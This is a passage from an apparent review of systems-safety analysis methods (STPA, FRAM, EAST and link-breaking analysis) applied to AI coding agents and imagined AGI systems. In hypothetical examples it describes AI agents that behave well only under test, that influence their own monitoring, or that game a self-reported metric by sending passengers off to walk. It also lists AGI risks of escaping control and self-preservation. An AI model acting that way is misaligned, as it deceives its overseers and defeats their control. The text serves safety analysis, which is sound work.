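The control structure has 15 controllers and 21 rows, each describing a command, the process it affects and the feedback that should come back. The researchers found about 50 points where this structure was incomplete or inconsistent. The public documents describe monitoring and technical restrictions in some detail but are much thinner on who decides the policies. For four control actions, they name nobody who carries them out:

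- maintaining the policy on what the model may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries;
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the model's work when confidence in it falls;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

California law requires both the summaries and the incident reports, so outsiders have a particular interest in who is responsible for them. Someone inside each company may well do all four jobs, but the finding is about what the public can verify. A company could address it by naming the role responsible.

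A related gap is that the documents specify four technical safeguards, such as the restricted working environment, but not who writes the policy each one enforces. Reviewers check changes one at a time, so many small exceptions could weaken a policy without anyone seeing their total effect.

Carlucci and colleagues also report that the documents name someone who can widen a model's deployment, by allowing temporary use before a full audit, but nobody who can narrow it. Their table slightly weakens this claim, because it gives the executive safety officer the power to "authorise or restrict" deployment in larger decisions about scale. The documents still do not identify who can pull back a model already in use, and staff would need to know this in a fast-moving incident.

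These are the easiest results in the study to check, since anyone can search the same documents for a name. They will also go out of date quickly, because a company can publish a new framework at any time.

### A stop command that arrives too late

For the STPA, the researchers simplified the company to three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer and the coding agent. Together these control the company's code. The six losses are confidential information, the integrity of ethical and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal compliance, and human control over the company's code and infrastructure. Eight hazards can lead to them:

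- H-1: the AI system has more permissions than its task needs.
- H-2: its output goes into use without an effective independent check.
- H-3: only automated components filter critical monitoring data before a person sees it.
- H-4: the safeguards do not match the model's real capabilities or autonomy.
- H-5: the task goes beyond what the company has validated the system to do.
- H-6: the system works faster than people can detect a problem and intervene.
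- H-7: the system influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data used to judge it.
- H-8: other systems depend on it in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier version.

The analysis covers seven commands and lists 22 unsafe control actions. In the one the study highlights, the safety team orders an instance of the agent to stop, but only after that instance has produced harmful output. The command is correct and the stop mechanism works. The delay may come from a decision procedure with too many stages or from a warning that sits in a queue.

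Some figures from the public documents make this plausible. Human review can follow about 30 minutes after an interaction ends, while some tasks run for hours or a whole day. If an agent makes a harmful change one hour into a six-hour session, no automatic check blocks it, and review follows half an hour after the session ends, nobody looks at the change for five and a half hours. The remote operator has a similar problem when she approves a path from old images, although her delay lasts seconds.

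Carlucci and colleagues derive a constraint from H-6: oversight must be quick enough to catch any safety-relevant action, and if it isn't, the company must slow the agent down or hold back its output until the reviewers catch up. The requirement is usable, but unlike the taxi's two-second limit, it doesn't specify a time, because the public documents do not show how quickly harm could follow.

The table of unsafe control actions links the late stop command to H-1, H-2 and H-4 but not to H-6, the hazard about speed, which seems the closest match. The column for commands that last too long or stop too soon is empty for all seven, though a permission granted for one task and left in force afterwards would fit there. The study covers that case elsewhere, as a failure to change permissions, so the empty column may matter little.

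### Controls that weaken in ordinary use

Analysts use the third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to look for problems in work that is going normally. Erik Hollnagel described it in a 2012 book. The analyst divides the work into functions, which are activities such as "review the code", and records up to six aspects of each: what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what it uses up, what regulates it, and its time limits. She then draws a line wherever one function's output feeds another, and examines how ordinary variation could spread along these lines and combine.

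In the taxi example, the images may arrive a little late, the operator may be a little hurried, and the firefighters may be a little quick to lay a hose. Each variation is harmless on an ordinary day, but together they could cause the taxi to drive onto the hose. In FRAM, this combined effect is called resonance.

Carlucci and colleagues modelled six functions. Four of them cover a developer setting tasks for the agent, the agent writing code, reviewers and automated tests deciding whether to accept it, and a monitoring team examining the sessions. The other two provide the computing infrastructure and the policies. The researchers used the model to derive four patterns in which sound controls lose their effect.

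In **correlated drift**, safeguards weaken together over weeks or months because staff adjust all of them under the same pressure to save time. Staff add exceptions to permissions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each adjustment is reasonable, but together they may leave a company that counts four layers of protection with much less protection than it thinks.

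When a company installs a more capable model, the effect is similar but immediate, because the monitoring rules and review requirements still suit the old model.

**Codebase saturation** is a slow feedback cycle. The agent reads the company's code before writing more, and reviewers judge new code against what is already there. As the agent's work accumulates in the code, tests and documentation, any systematic bias it has becomes part of the standard that people use to judge the agent's later work.

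**Rationale-anchored review** can occur on the first day. The agent supplies an explanation with its code, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code fits it instead of assessing the code independently. More time would not fully solve this, because careful reviewers read the explanation too. A company could have reviewers write down their own view of the code before they see the agent's explanation.

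In principle, an analyst could use STPA to find each of these problems as a cause of some unsafe command. She is more likely to look for them with FRAM, because a FRAM analysis does not have to begin with something going wrong.

### How far the study can be trusted

FRAM is a method for observing work as people actually do it, but Carlucci and colleagues observed no such work and had no operational data from any company. Their four patterns are therefore hypotheses about what could happen. The study also does not rank its hazards, because estimating likelihood and severity would require incident histories and review figures that only the developers hold. The researchers thought that numbers derived from public documents would look more solid than they were. A safety team inside a company would therefore receive a long list of possible hazards with no indication of where to start.

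The researchers used language models in all three analyses. The language models helped to read the source documents, suggested links and patterns for the FRAM model, and wrote about 250 loss scenarios, which a separate instance then sorted into general types. The researchers checked the output but warn that such help can skew which scenarios people consider. The language models may also reason in ways similar to the coding agent under study.

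The researchers had to make one change to FRAM, which assumes that technology performs steadily and that most variation comes from people. They overrode this assumption because a coding agent's output varies about as much as a person's, but at the speed and scale of a machine. They suggest FRAM may need a formal extension for functions that are neither human nor conventional technology. They also dropped two patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. Reporting the dropped patterns makes the remaining four somewhat more credible.

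Carlucci and colleagues conclude that the three methods find risks that tests of the model alone would miss. That is almost true by definition, because testing a model does not cover who reviews its code. A harder comparison would set the methods against experienced security engineers given the same documents and the same amount of time. The engineers would probably also identify over-trusting reviewers and forgotten permissions.

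The most practical result is a set of measurements that could show whether drift is happening. They include the time from an alert to an intervention, the volume of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. The researchers propose that companies publish summaries and share the full figures confidentially with an auditor, because some details could help an attacker.

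### What people believe about the AI system

If people are trying to control an AI system, the most important process model is their own mental model of that system. Barrett and colleagues based their account of loss of control on this arrangement, in which a human controller supervises a system containing an AI while it operates. For each part of the control loop, they listed ways in which the characteristics of advanced AI could break it.

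The controller's beliefs about the AI can be wrong in several ways. She may think it pursues the goal its developers intended when they rewarded a slightly different one, or training produced a different one by accident. It may have behaved well in tests only because it could tell they were tests. She may underestimate its abilities and rely on weak safeguards, or overestimate them and give it work it cannot do. Its surroundings may also have changed since training, so that its past behaviour no longer predicts what it will do.

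She can also make inadequate decisions even when her beliefs are correct. The system may act faster than she can respond. Regulators may have set no clear limits, or an organisation may have relaxed its rules after a period without accidents that was due more to luck than to safety. People may also refuse to switch off a system they have come to depend on. For example, a remote operator can order one taxi to stay where it is, but a company whose whole business runs on the same software would find it very hard to stop every taxi in a city.

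Analysts can use the table of causes as prompts during STPA's last two steps. Reading it from cause to effect may also help regulators who want to know what a given property of AI could lead to. Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and found it straightforward to apply. People usually find their own prompts easy to use, so this is weak evidence of how easy a newcomer would find them. Sean Fillingham worked on both this study and the one of the coding agent, so the similarities between them are not independent confirmation.

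The table gives analysts AI-specific causes that the handbook's general lists lack, but it covers only one simple arrangement. It leaves out teams of several AI agents, systems that modify themselves, and controllers that combine a person with an AI, a category that includes many human-AI teams.

### An AI system with its own ends

Leveson designed STPA for losses that nobody intends. An AI system might instead pursue a goal that conflicts with its owner's and resist interference. Carlucci and colleagues' four patterns do not cover this, because FRAM assumes that people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions.

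Work on human attackers gives some idea of how well STPA works against deliberate opposition. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University uses a security version, STPA-Sec, in which the analyst looks for attacks as well as accidents that could cause an unsafe control action. It is based on the idea that both depend on the same design flaws, so one remedy may prevent both. The SEI has also promoted STPA for AI since at least January 2024, when Schulker (2024), in *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, presented it for software that contains language models. In a public webcast, SEI (2026) recommends it for building stronger assurance about the safety and security of systems that include AI.

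Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026), in *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, ran an exercise in which a defending team used STPA-Sec to protect an imagined surveillance system. In that system, AI agents let one operator supervise a group of drones. An attacking team, with incomplete knowledge of the design, used a modified version of the same method. Both teams identified the same four losses, though they ranked them differently. The defenders missed one hazard that the attackers listed, a drone becoming uncontrollable.

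The attackers proposed 21 attacks, 20 of which were relevant to the system. The defenders had not anticipated 11 of the 21. Ten of the 21 would have succeeded at least in part. The teams seem to have judged whether attacks would succeed largely on paper, since Walsh and colleagues note that one attack still needed a practical test.

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec lets defenders anticipate attacks. Their figures only partly support this, because the defenders missed about half of the attacks. Without a second defending team using another method, nobody can tell whether that is a good result. The exercise does give a reason to have two teams analyse a system from opposite sides. For a coding agent, one team could take the company's side while the other looks for losses that an agent with conflicting goals might cause. Human analysts playing the agent would miss any strategies that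 people wouldn't think of.

Much of STPA still applies to an agent of this kind. Code that goes into use without an independent check is a hazard whether the agent has made a mistake or is acting against the company. STPA's lack of probabilities matters less here, because an agent that can choose when to act may make a rare circumstance likely, and past frequencies would then be a poor guide.

Loss scenarios are harder to write for an agent with its own goal, because it may change its behaviour in response to a new safeguard. The delay in the taxi's images, by contrast, will not grow in response to the company's two-second limit. The analyst would have to repeat her analysis after adding each safeguard and assume that the agent knows about it. She also has to treat all feedback that passes through the agent as doubtful at the same time, instead of considering one faulty signal at a time.

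The taxi company example shows why the source of feedback matters. Suppose the AI agent, which cuts waiting times by asking passengers to get out and walk, also reports those times. The reported figure falls to almost nothing, and the managers are pleased. An analyst who draws the control structure can see that the company's only information about the agent's performance comes from the agent itself. She can recommend a separate source, such as a call to each passenger, without knowing how the agent reasons.

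The analyst cannot tell from the diagram whether the agent will obey a command to stop. Barrett and colleagues suggest that modelling a very capable system might reveal that no effective control structure exists and that nobody should build the system. But the analyst would need evidence about the system to reach that conclusion, and their table includes systems that behave well only under test. They do not try to address alignment, the problem of giving an AI system the goals its makers intend, and they leave open whether the framework applies to AGI. Until there is better evidence, an analyst can treat any safety constraint that depends on the agent's cooperation as unenforced, and ask what else in the system would enforce it.

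## EAST: mapping tasks, agents and information as networks

Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork (EAST) covers every person and machine that holds or passes on information the work depends on. The taxi company's control structure leaves out the fire officer because he cannot command the taxi, but an EAST analyst would include him from the start because he knows exactly where the hose is.

### Origins in military command

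British researchers developed EAST in the 2000s, in a defence research programme, to study command and control, in which many people in different places share information to direct an operation. More than 90 ergonomics methods already existed, so *Event analysis of systemic teamwork (EAST)*, the 2006 paper by Guy Walker and colleagues that set out the method, combined five of them instead of adding another:

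- HTA, to describe the tasks;
- coordination demand analysis, which scores how much teamwork each task needs;
- the communications usage diagram, which records how people send each message and the drawbacks of that medium;
- social network analysis, which maps who communicates with whom;
- the critical decision method, an interview in which people go back over their main decisions and the information they used.

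The results were summarized in a chart of who did what and when, and in a network of the information people had used.

Walker, Stanton and colleagues (2009), in *Using an integrated methods approach to analyse the emergent properties*, applied EAST to a British Army headquarters during a training exercise. They transcribed video and audio recordings of the staff planning an operation against a simulated enemy force, and interviewed key people during the process. One of the seven nodes in the resulting social network was the collection of maps, overlays and other planning materials, which scored as high for prominence as the general command staff.

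The network's structure also changed as the work went on. Its density, the share of possible links in use, was 0.03 while the commander gave a briefing and 0.20 while the planning staff reviewed options together. The staff used between 6 and 13 of 18 key pieces of information at each stage of planning.

Walker and colleagues stress that EAST describes what people did, not what they should or could have done. It is therefore good for recording how a working headquarters operates, but a less obvious choice for a system that nobody has built. The method was also slow, because the analyst had to carry out several other methods first. Later users therefore built the task, agent and information networks directly from the data. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* lists uses in aviation, air traffic control, railway maintenance and the emergency services.

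### Three networks and the data behind them

| Network | Nodes | The analyst draws a link when | Usual data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Tasks, often from the upper levels of an HTA | One task follows or depends on another | Observation, procedures, task analysis |
| Social | People, machines and organisations | One agent communicates with another | Recordings, message logs, interviews |
| Information | Facts and concepts that the agents use | Two concepts occur in the same sentence or are otherwise closely related | Transcripts of conversations and interviews |

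Stanton's *Distributed situational awareness (DSA) in sociotechnical systems (STS)* illustrates the procedure with a submarine crew returning to periscope depth. Each line of the transcript gives the time, the sender, the receiver and the words spoken. Counting senders and receivers produces a social network of nine nodes and 29 links, which carried 196 messages. The operations officer sent 66 messages and received 37, while one station received ten and sent none. The nodes of the information network, such as "contacts", come from the words spoken.

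Linking words that share a sentence is quick but crude. The analyst links "hose" to "lane" whether the remote operator says "there is a hose in the lane" or "there is no hose in the lane".

The analyst can then combine the networks. Tasks and agents together show who does what, much as a coloured HTA does. Tasks and information show what each task requires. Agents and information show who has what, which is the most useful combination for the taxi. This is the position just before the operator approves the path across the hose:

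| Information | Vehicle software | Operator | Passenger | Fire officer | Dispatcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hose lies across the open lane | In its images, but not recognised | No | Perhaps | Yes | No |
| When the camera took each image | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The path the taxi will follow | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Nobody has all three facts. The table also suggests a remedy that the earlier analyses of the taxi did not. The passenger may be able to see the hose through the window and already has an intercom to the operator, so the operator could ask the passenger what is on the road ahead before she approves a path.

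### Distributed situation awareness

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on. Psychologists have usually treated it as something in one person's mind, though some have extended it to a picture shared by a team. EAST is instead based on distributed situation awareness, which Salmon and colleagues, as quoted in *On Distributed Cognition While Designing an AI System for Adapted Learning*, define as "the system's collective knowledge regarding a situation". This knowledge is spread over people and machines.

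Walker and colleagues prefer this view for three reasons. People in a command post have to interpret events, so they often have no single objective picture to share. They also pursue different sub-goals and use different information to do so. They need compatible awareness. The taxi's operator has to know which parts of the lane are clear, but the dispatcher only has to know that the street is closed. Sending the dispatcher every camera image would give him a more complete picture but would probably make him worse at his job.

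EAST treats people and machines alike because information can affect the outcome whether a person or a machine holds it. Walker and colleagues describe a map display that updates an enemy unit's position while nobody is watching. The system's information has changed, and an officer who looks at the map later will act on it. Their approach draws on distributed cognition, a theory that Edwin Hutchins applied in 1995 to airline cockpits, where crew and instruments remember and calculate together.

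Other researchers limit situation awareness to agents that can understand. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) holds that machines without intelligence have no situation awareness and so cannot share in a team's. It accepts that AI agents can do both, but argues that they need cognitive architectures corresponding to human psychology to exchange information well with people. *Distributed Situation Awareness and Vehicle Automation* calls the concept of situation awareness itself contentious.

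Part of this dispute is about the word "awareness". An analyst can map where information is without settling it, though she still has to decide what counts as having information. The taxi's camera has recorded the hose, but the software has no category for it. If storing an image is enough, the vehicle has the information, and the network will look better than it is. For AI systems, it works better to count an agent as having a piece of information only if it can use that information in its task.

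### The taxi's network in numbers

Suppose the analyst finds eight directed links among the five agents:

- vehicle to operator, and operator to vehicle;
- vehicle to passenger;
- passenger to operator, and operator to passenger;
- fire officer to vehicle, because the camera records his wave;
- dispatcher to operator, and operator to dispatcher.

She can describe this network with a few standard measures. Let *n* be the number of nodes and *e* the number of directed links. Let *a(i,j)* be 1 if there is a link from *i* to *j*, and 0 otherwise. Let *d(j,i)* be the smallest number of links a message needs to get from *j* to *i*.

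- **Density** = *e* / [*n*(*n* − 1)]. This is the share of possible links that exist.
- **In-degree** of *i* = Σⱼ *a(j,i)*. This is the number of agents that send to *i*.
- **Out-degree** of *i* = Σⱼ *a(i,j)*. This is the number of agents that *i* sends to.
- **Closeness** of *i* = (*n* − 1) / Σⱼ *d(j,i)*. A high value means that information from the other agents reaches *i* in few steps.
- **Betweenness** of *i* = Σ [*σ(s,t;i)* / *σ(s,t)*] / [(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)]. Here *σ(s,t)* is the number of shortest routes from *s* to *t*, and *σ(s,t;i)* is the number of those that pass through *i*. The sum covers every ordered pair of other agents that a route connects.

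Five agents could have 5 × 4 = 20 directed links, so the density is 8/20 = 0.40. For betweenness, there are 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs of other agents to consider for each node. The operator lies on the shortest route for six of them:

- from the vehicle to the dispatcher;
- from the passenger to the vehicle and to the dispatcher;
- from the fire officer to the dispatcher;
- from the dispatcher to the vehicle and to the passenger.

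Her betweenness is therefore 6/12 = 0.50. The vehicle lies on the fire officer's routes to the operator, the passenger and the dispatcher, so its betweenness is 3/12 = 0.25.

| Agent | In-degree | Out-degree | Closeness | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 3 | 3 | 4/5 = 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Vehicle | 2 | 2 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Passenger | 2 | 1 | 4/6 = 0.67 | 0 |
| Dispatcher | 1 | 1 | 4/8 = 0.50 | 0 |
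| Fire officer | 0 | 1 | 0 (no route to him) | 0 |

Closeness here is based on the number of steps towards an agent. Some analysts use the steps away from it instead, but in this network that version is undefined for everyone except the fire officer, because none of the others can reach him. Analysts should report which version they used and how their software treats missing routes.

Under a common rule, a node is key if its score is more than one standard deviation above the mean. The mean betweenness in the taxi's network is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.20, so the threshold is 0.35 and only the operator exceeds it. The company would want to know about her workload because the dispatcher learns nothing about the street if she is busy with another taxi.

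The fire officer comes last on in-degree and closeness, and ties for last with the passenger and the dispatcher on out-degree and betweenness. He has the most important fact in the scene, but the measures only count connections, not what an agent knows. The most useful number in his row is the zero for in-degree, which means that he receives no link and so cannot learn whether the car understood him. He can see that the taxi is standing still, but it was already stopped before he waved.

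### Drivers who become monitors

In 2017, Banks and Stanton used EAST to study how drivers change from operating the car to monitoring it as automation takes over more of the driving. They built task, social and information networks from an existing HTA of driving and from comments that drivers had spoken aloud in an earlier study. By removing links from these networks, they found that a driver who turns briefly to something other than driving can dramatically change the structure of the system. This shows how much the model depends on an attentive driver, but it does not measure how often such lapses lead to a crash.

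In an earlier simulator experiment, reported in *Contrasting models of driver behaviour in emergencies using retrospective verbalisations*, Banks and Stanton (2015) asked drivers to describe their thinking after an emergency and turned the descriptions into networks. With more automation, the steps between noticing a hazard and responding to it stayed much the same, but the links between them became significantly weaker. The researchers warn that automation may therefore not improve safety as expected. However, the data were drivers' memories, so a weak link could mean that drivers did less of that thinking or that they recalled less of it.

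In *Distributed Cognition on the road*, Banks, Stanton and colleagues later extended the approach to a whole road system. They compared today's roads with future ones on which automated vehicles exchange data with each other and with roadside equipment. Four specialists from a car manufacturer checked the social networks, together with human factors researchers from the University of Nottingham.

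| Measure | Today's roads | Connected, automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the social network | 13 | 13 |
| Density | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Diameter (the longest of the shortest routes) | 5 | 4 |
| Status of vehicles | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| Status of drivers | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Status of traffic centre operators | 1.17 | 1.17 |

Status here means sociometric status, the number of communications an agent sends and receives, divided by *n* − 1. In the future system, vehicles replace the people in the traffic control centre as the most prominent agents. Drivers gain links too, and in the task network some of them also have to supervise a car that steers itself. The information network grows from 53 nodes to 71. Drivers are therefore part of a busier network, even though the car does more of the driving.

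Banks and colleagues conclude that the new technology appears to make the network more efficient, but their figures only weakly support this. The future network is hypothetical, and the researchers added the links they expected the technology to create, so density was bound to rise. Extra links can also spread a wrong message faster or distract a driver. The paper reports 45 connections for the future network, but its density and status figures both imply 57, so the comparison is best treated as approximate.

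The choice of key agents also depends on the threshold. Banks and colleagues mark drivers as key in both networks, but under the one-standard-deviation rule, only vehicles and traffic centre operators would qualify in either network. A designer who used that list to decide whose needs to study first would leave out drivers.

Stanton has also described an EAST analysis of the collision in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The researchers built the three networks and marked 9 of 16 tasks, 5 of 19 agents and 8 of 26 pieces of information as having failed. The safety driver had not watched the road properly, but the car had not monitored her alertness or warned her to take over, and its automatic emergency braking was disabled. The networks show these failures together, which makes it harder to blame the driver alone. But investigators had already examined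 the crash, so the analysis doesn't show that EAST would have revealed the danger beforehand.

### Timing, content, authority and understanding

An ordinary EAST network combines everything that happened into one diagram, so every link seems to be available all the time. *Analysing dynamic work systems using DynEAST* (2022) shows what this can hide. Its researchers observed one night of track maintenance in New South Wales, where an officer coordinated five teams and a signaller. Before work began, the teams had to clamp and lock certain points (the movable rails that switch trains between tracks) and confirm that they had done so. One team apparently never confirmed, and about 20 minutes later the officer authorised it to enter the track.

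An ordinary network would not have shown this, because the same team and officer discussed the same points later, when the team removed the clamps, and that exchange alone would have produced the link. The researchers instead built 40 small networks, one for each exchange, and put them in order of time to see which information each agent had received and how long ago. The signaller, for example, had last heard the protection plan 50 minutes before the teams' briefing.

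This answers the objection about timing but takes much more work. The evidence comes from notes that one observer took while following one officer for one night, so he could have missed a message. For the taxi, the analyst would need separate networks for the moments before and after the firefighters lay the hose. She would also have to record the four-second delay on the link from the vehicle to the operator, because the order of the exchanges alone does not show that an image is old.

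A link shows that information passed, and an analyst can thicken it if messages are frequent, but it looks the same whether the messages are true or false. In the Tempe collision, for example, the car's software classified the pedestrian first as an unknown object, then as a car and finally as a bicycle. Stanton lists wrong information among the problems EAST still has to address. This is a serious gap for AI systems, which often fail by giving a wrong answer promptly and through the proper channel.

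EAST networks also don't show who has authority. The operator's order to the vehicle and the passenger's request to the operator both appear as single arrows. In the army headquarters, the principal planning staff scored 1.33 for centrality and their commander only 1.11. The scores correctly reflect how much they communicated, but not who was in charge. STPA's control structure separates commands from feedback, so an analyst who needs to know who can stop the taxi should draw one as well.

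Finally, a link does not show whether the receiver understood the message. Soldiers check this on the radio by repeating messages back, and an analyst can look for pairs of agents with links in both directions, where such a check is possible. The taxi has three such pairs, all involving the operator. Suppose its designers add a roof light that flashes when the software detects a person waving. The fire officer now has an incoming link, and the density rises to 9/20 = 0.45, but he still doesn't know whether the software interpreted his wave as "come through" or "go back". If the roof instead displayed an arrow showing which way the taxi was about to move, he could see the interpretation and have a chance to correct it, but the social network would show the same link for the arrow as for the light.

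## Removing links and functions: two studies of imagined AGI systems

In EAST Broken Links (EAST-BL), the analyst assesses risk by removing one link at a time from an EAST network and asking what would go wrong if the information that link carries did not arrive. A related method removes functions instead of links. One group of researchers has used both methods to look for risks in AGI systems that exist only as written descriptions.

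### Breaking a link

Stanton and Harvey proposed EAST-BL in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems* (2017) as an alternative to methods such as SHERPA, which start from a list of human errors. They assume that most, if not all, accidents happen at least partly because information fails to pass between agents or tasks. In 1987, for example, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left harbour with its bow doors open and capsized. An analyst looking for human error might stop at the sailor who should have closed the doors, while one looking for a broken link would ask why the bridge received no report that they were open.

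The analyst first builds the three EAST networks and combines them to see which information each link should carry. Then, for each item of information carried by each link in the task and social networks, she writes down what could happen if it did not arrive, along with a remedy. She does not break the links between items of information because, Stanton and Harvey argue, information fails only when an agent or task fails to pass it on.

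For the link from the vehicle software to the remote operator, the taxi company's results might look like this:

| Information not passed | Resulting risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Request for help | The operator does not know that the taxi has stopped, and it goes on blocking a fire engine | The taxi's screen asks the passenger to call the operator if nobody answers within a minute |
| Camera images | The operator approves a path without seeing the street | The software rejects any approval made without images |
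| Proposed path | The operator has to draw a path herself, which takes longer | The software sends the path again until the console confirms receipt |
| Whether the taxi is moving | The operator sends a new path after the taxi has set off | The software holds the taxi still while she draws |

The first remedy makes good use of the network, which shows that a message can still reach the operator through the passenger when the direct link is down.

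The table does not include the hose accident because EAST-BL treats a link as either whole or broken, and in that accident the images arrive, but four seconds late. If the analyst had listed "when the camera took each image" as a separate item, she would have found the accident by removing that item. The results therefore depend on how finely she divides the information.

Stanton and Harvey tried the method on a Royal Navy training exercise in which a Hawk jet flies low over the sea to imitate a missile attacking a frigate. The Hawk has no radar altimeter, which measures height above the sea accurately, and one of the jets struck the sea in 2000. After interviewing an expert and reading official documents, the researchers drew networks of seven agents, ten tasks and 25 items of information. One agent is the sea itself, which is a source of information for four others and receives none. The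 researchers identified 137 risks by breaking 19 links between agents and 12 between tasks.

Stanton and Harvey's most interesting result is that a safety measure can move risk from one group to another. The Navy had raised the jet's minimum height to protect the pilots. A jet at the new height no longer flies like a missile skimming the waves, so the frigate's crew get less realistic practice and may be in more danger in a real attack. Stanton and Harvey present this as a discovery, but their history of the case already lists poorer training as a possible result of the change. Breaking the links shows how the two risks are connected, though the researchers probably knew about both beforehand.

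Some of the remedies add little. For example, if pilots do not learn the results of a risk assessment, the remedy is to tell them the results. Stanton and Harvey accept that nobody can know whether a network is complete, and advise analysts to assume that it isn't. They suggest that future studies break several links at once. Breaking two at a time would give 465 pairs for the 31 links in the Hawk study.

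### Breaking a function

Work Domain Analysis describes what a system is for and what it has to work with, without specifying who does what. It is the first phase of cognitive work analysis, which Salmon, Jenkins and colleagues compared with HTA. Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan's *Work Domain Analysis* explains its theory and procedure, using a home as the example.

The analyst draws an abstraction hierarchy, a diagram that usually has five levels. Part of the hierarchy for the taxi might contain these nodes:

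| Level | What it contains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Why the system exists | Get the taxi and its passenger safely out of the street |
| Values and priorities | Standards for judging success | Keep people safe; avoid delaying the fire crew; keep passengers' waits short |
| Functions | What has to happen, whoever does it | See the street; choose a path; exchange information with people at the scene |
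| Processes | What the physical objects can do | Record images; carry speech; turn the wheels |
| Objects | Equipment and surroundings | Cameras; intercom; data link; hoses |

Lines join related nodes on neighbouring levels. The linked nodes above a given node show why the system needs it, and those below show how the system provides it. For example, the intercom carries speech, which lets the operator exchange information with the passenger and so helps to keep people safe.

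In Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes (WDA-BN), the analyst supposes that a node is missing or works badly, and works out how this affects the rest of the system. If the node "exchange information with people at the scene" fails, the fire officer's knowledge of the hose never reaches the operator. EAST-BL would not produce this result from the taxi's network, because it breaks existing links and that network has none from the fire officer to the operator.

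The analyst can also break a value. Suppose the AI agent in charge of stranded taxis cares about short waits but gives no weight to people's safety. The analyst then has to ask how such an agent would shorten the waits, and a fairly obvious answer is that it would tell passengers to get out and walk. SHERPA or STPA would give her much less help in thinking of this possibility. Even when she breaks values, though, she has to put both of them on the diagram first and imagine what the agent might do.

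In *Pathways to failure?*, Salmon had earlier used an abstraction hierarchy to predict ways a train and a road user could collide at a rail level crossing. He recommended testing the approach by comparing its predictions with real events. Unlike level crossings, AGI systems have no accident records to use for this comparison.

### A road network run by an AGI

Designers of a new system have to make decisions about work that nobody has done yet. Researchers call this the envisioned world problem. One response is to describe the future system in enough detail that analysts can study it as if it existed. *Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* does this for an AGI called the Multi-functional Intelligent Learning Traffic Optimisation Network, or MILTON.

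In the study, an Australian state government owns MILTON and uses it to manage the state's roads in about 2050. The researchers chose this date to fit predictions from a 2016 survey of experts. MILTON's goals are to make the roads safer, more efficient, less harmful to the environment and economically sustainable. It controls automated vehicles, electronic signs, roadside equipment and surveillance systems, and communicates with people through apps, radio, social media and their cars. Some people still drive conventional cars. A team of technicians, programmers and computer scientists monitors MILTON.

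Eight researchers built this world in three online workshops. In the first, they discussed which of today's road-management functions an AGI could take over. In the second and third, they drew an abstraction hierarchy of the new system. They used Read and colleagues' STAMP control structure of Australian roads and their own experience of road safety research.

Six of them then spent two days together building the task, social and information networks, which the other two reviewed. Nobody could watch MILTON at work, so they drew links where they expected tasks or agents to interact. The networks had these features:

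| Network | Nodes | Links | Density | Key nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 5 | 15 | .75 | Operating the AGI; managing public relations |
| Social | 33 | 546 | .51 | Personal apps; police; social media |
| Information | 41 | 433 | .27 | The AGI's behaviour; its objectives; the options it generates; incidents; road users' behaviour |

The five tasks cover 37 sub-tasks. The researchers kept the tasks broad so that the number of links to break would stay manageable. People monitor only one of the five, the management of the AGI itself.

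The researchers regard the social network as highly connected because an earlier EAST study of darknet markets found densities of only .20 to .26 among 12 or 13 agents. The comparison is weak because density in an imagined system depends on how many links the researchers thought of, and a different team could have drawn a sparser network for the same AGI.

### 363 risks

Breaking the links gave 363 risks, 141 from the task network and 222 from the social network. Many belong to more than one category, so the columns below add up to more than those totals.

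| Risk to, or of | Task links | Agent links |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 |
| Economic performance | 6 | 12 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 |
| Design | – | 26 |
| MILTON escaping human control | 11 | 10 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 |
| MILTON preserving itself | 1 | 2 |

Most of these are everyday problems. If MILTON doesn't pass crash data to vehicle manufacturers, they can't use it to make cars safer. If connected vehicles don't report traffic conditions, MILTON plans poor routes. These entries would also apply to a conventional traffic computer, and a road authority could use them as a checklist of the data any such system must share.

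The researchers say that earlier work on AGI risk had not identified the 73 risks to public relations. For example, MILTON might fail to tell the public how well it is meeting its goals. People could then stop trusting it, and the government might have to remove it even if the roads had become safer.

The researchers also sorted the risks by whether they would hinder improvements to MILTON, to the roads, or to both. All 141 risks from the task links fell into one of these groups (56, 23 and 62 respectively), as did 221 of the 222 from the agent links. *Forecasting emergent risks* treats this threat to learning as a core finding, but it follows almost directly from the method, because every entry begins with missing information and a system that learns from information will always learn less without it. The researchers grant that this may seem obvious, but they think it is worth stating because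 few studies had considered what an AGI would need to know in a particular job.

The 21 risks of escape from human control are the most specific to AGI. Of the six examples in the paper, five come from breaking the same link, from MILTON to its human controllers. MILTON could fail to pass on its plans, behaviour, reasons, awareness of the situation, or "imagination" (the researchers' term for its simulations of possible actions). The sixth comes from a task link. If the people managing the AGI do not pass on its objectives, it may choose its own.

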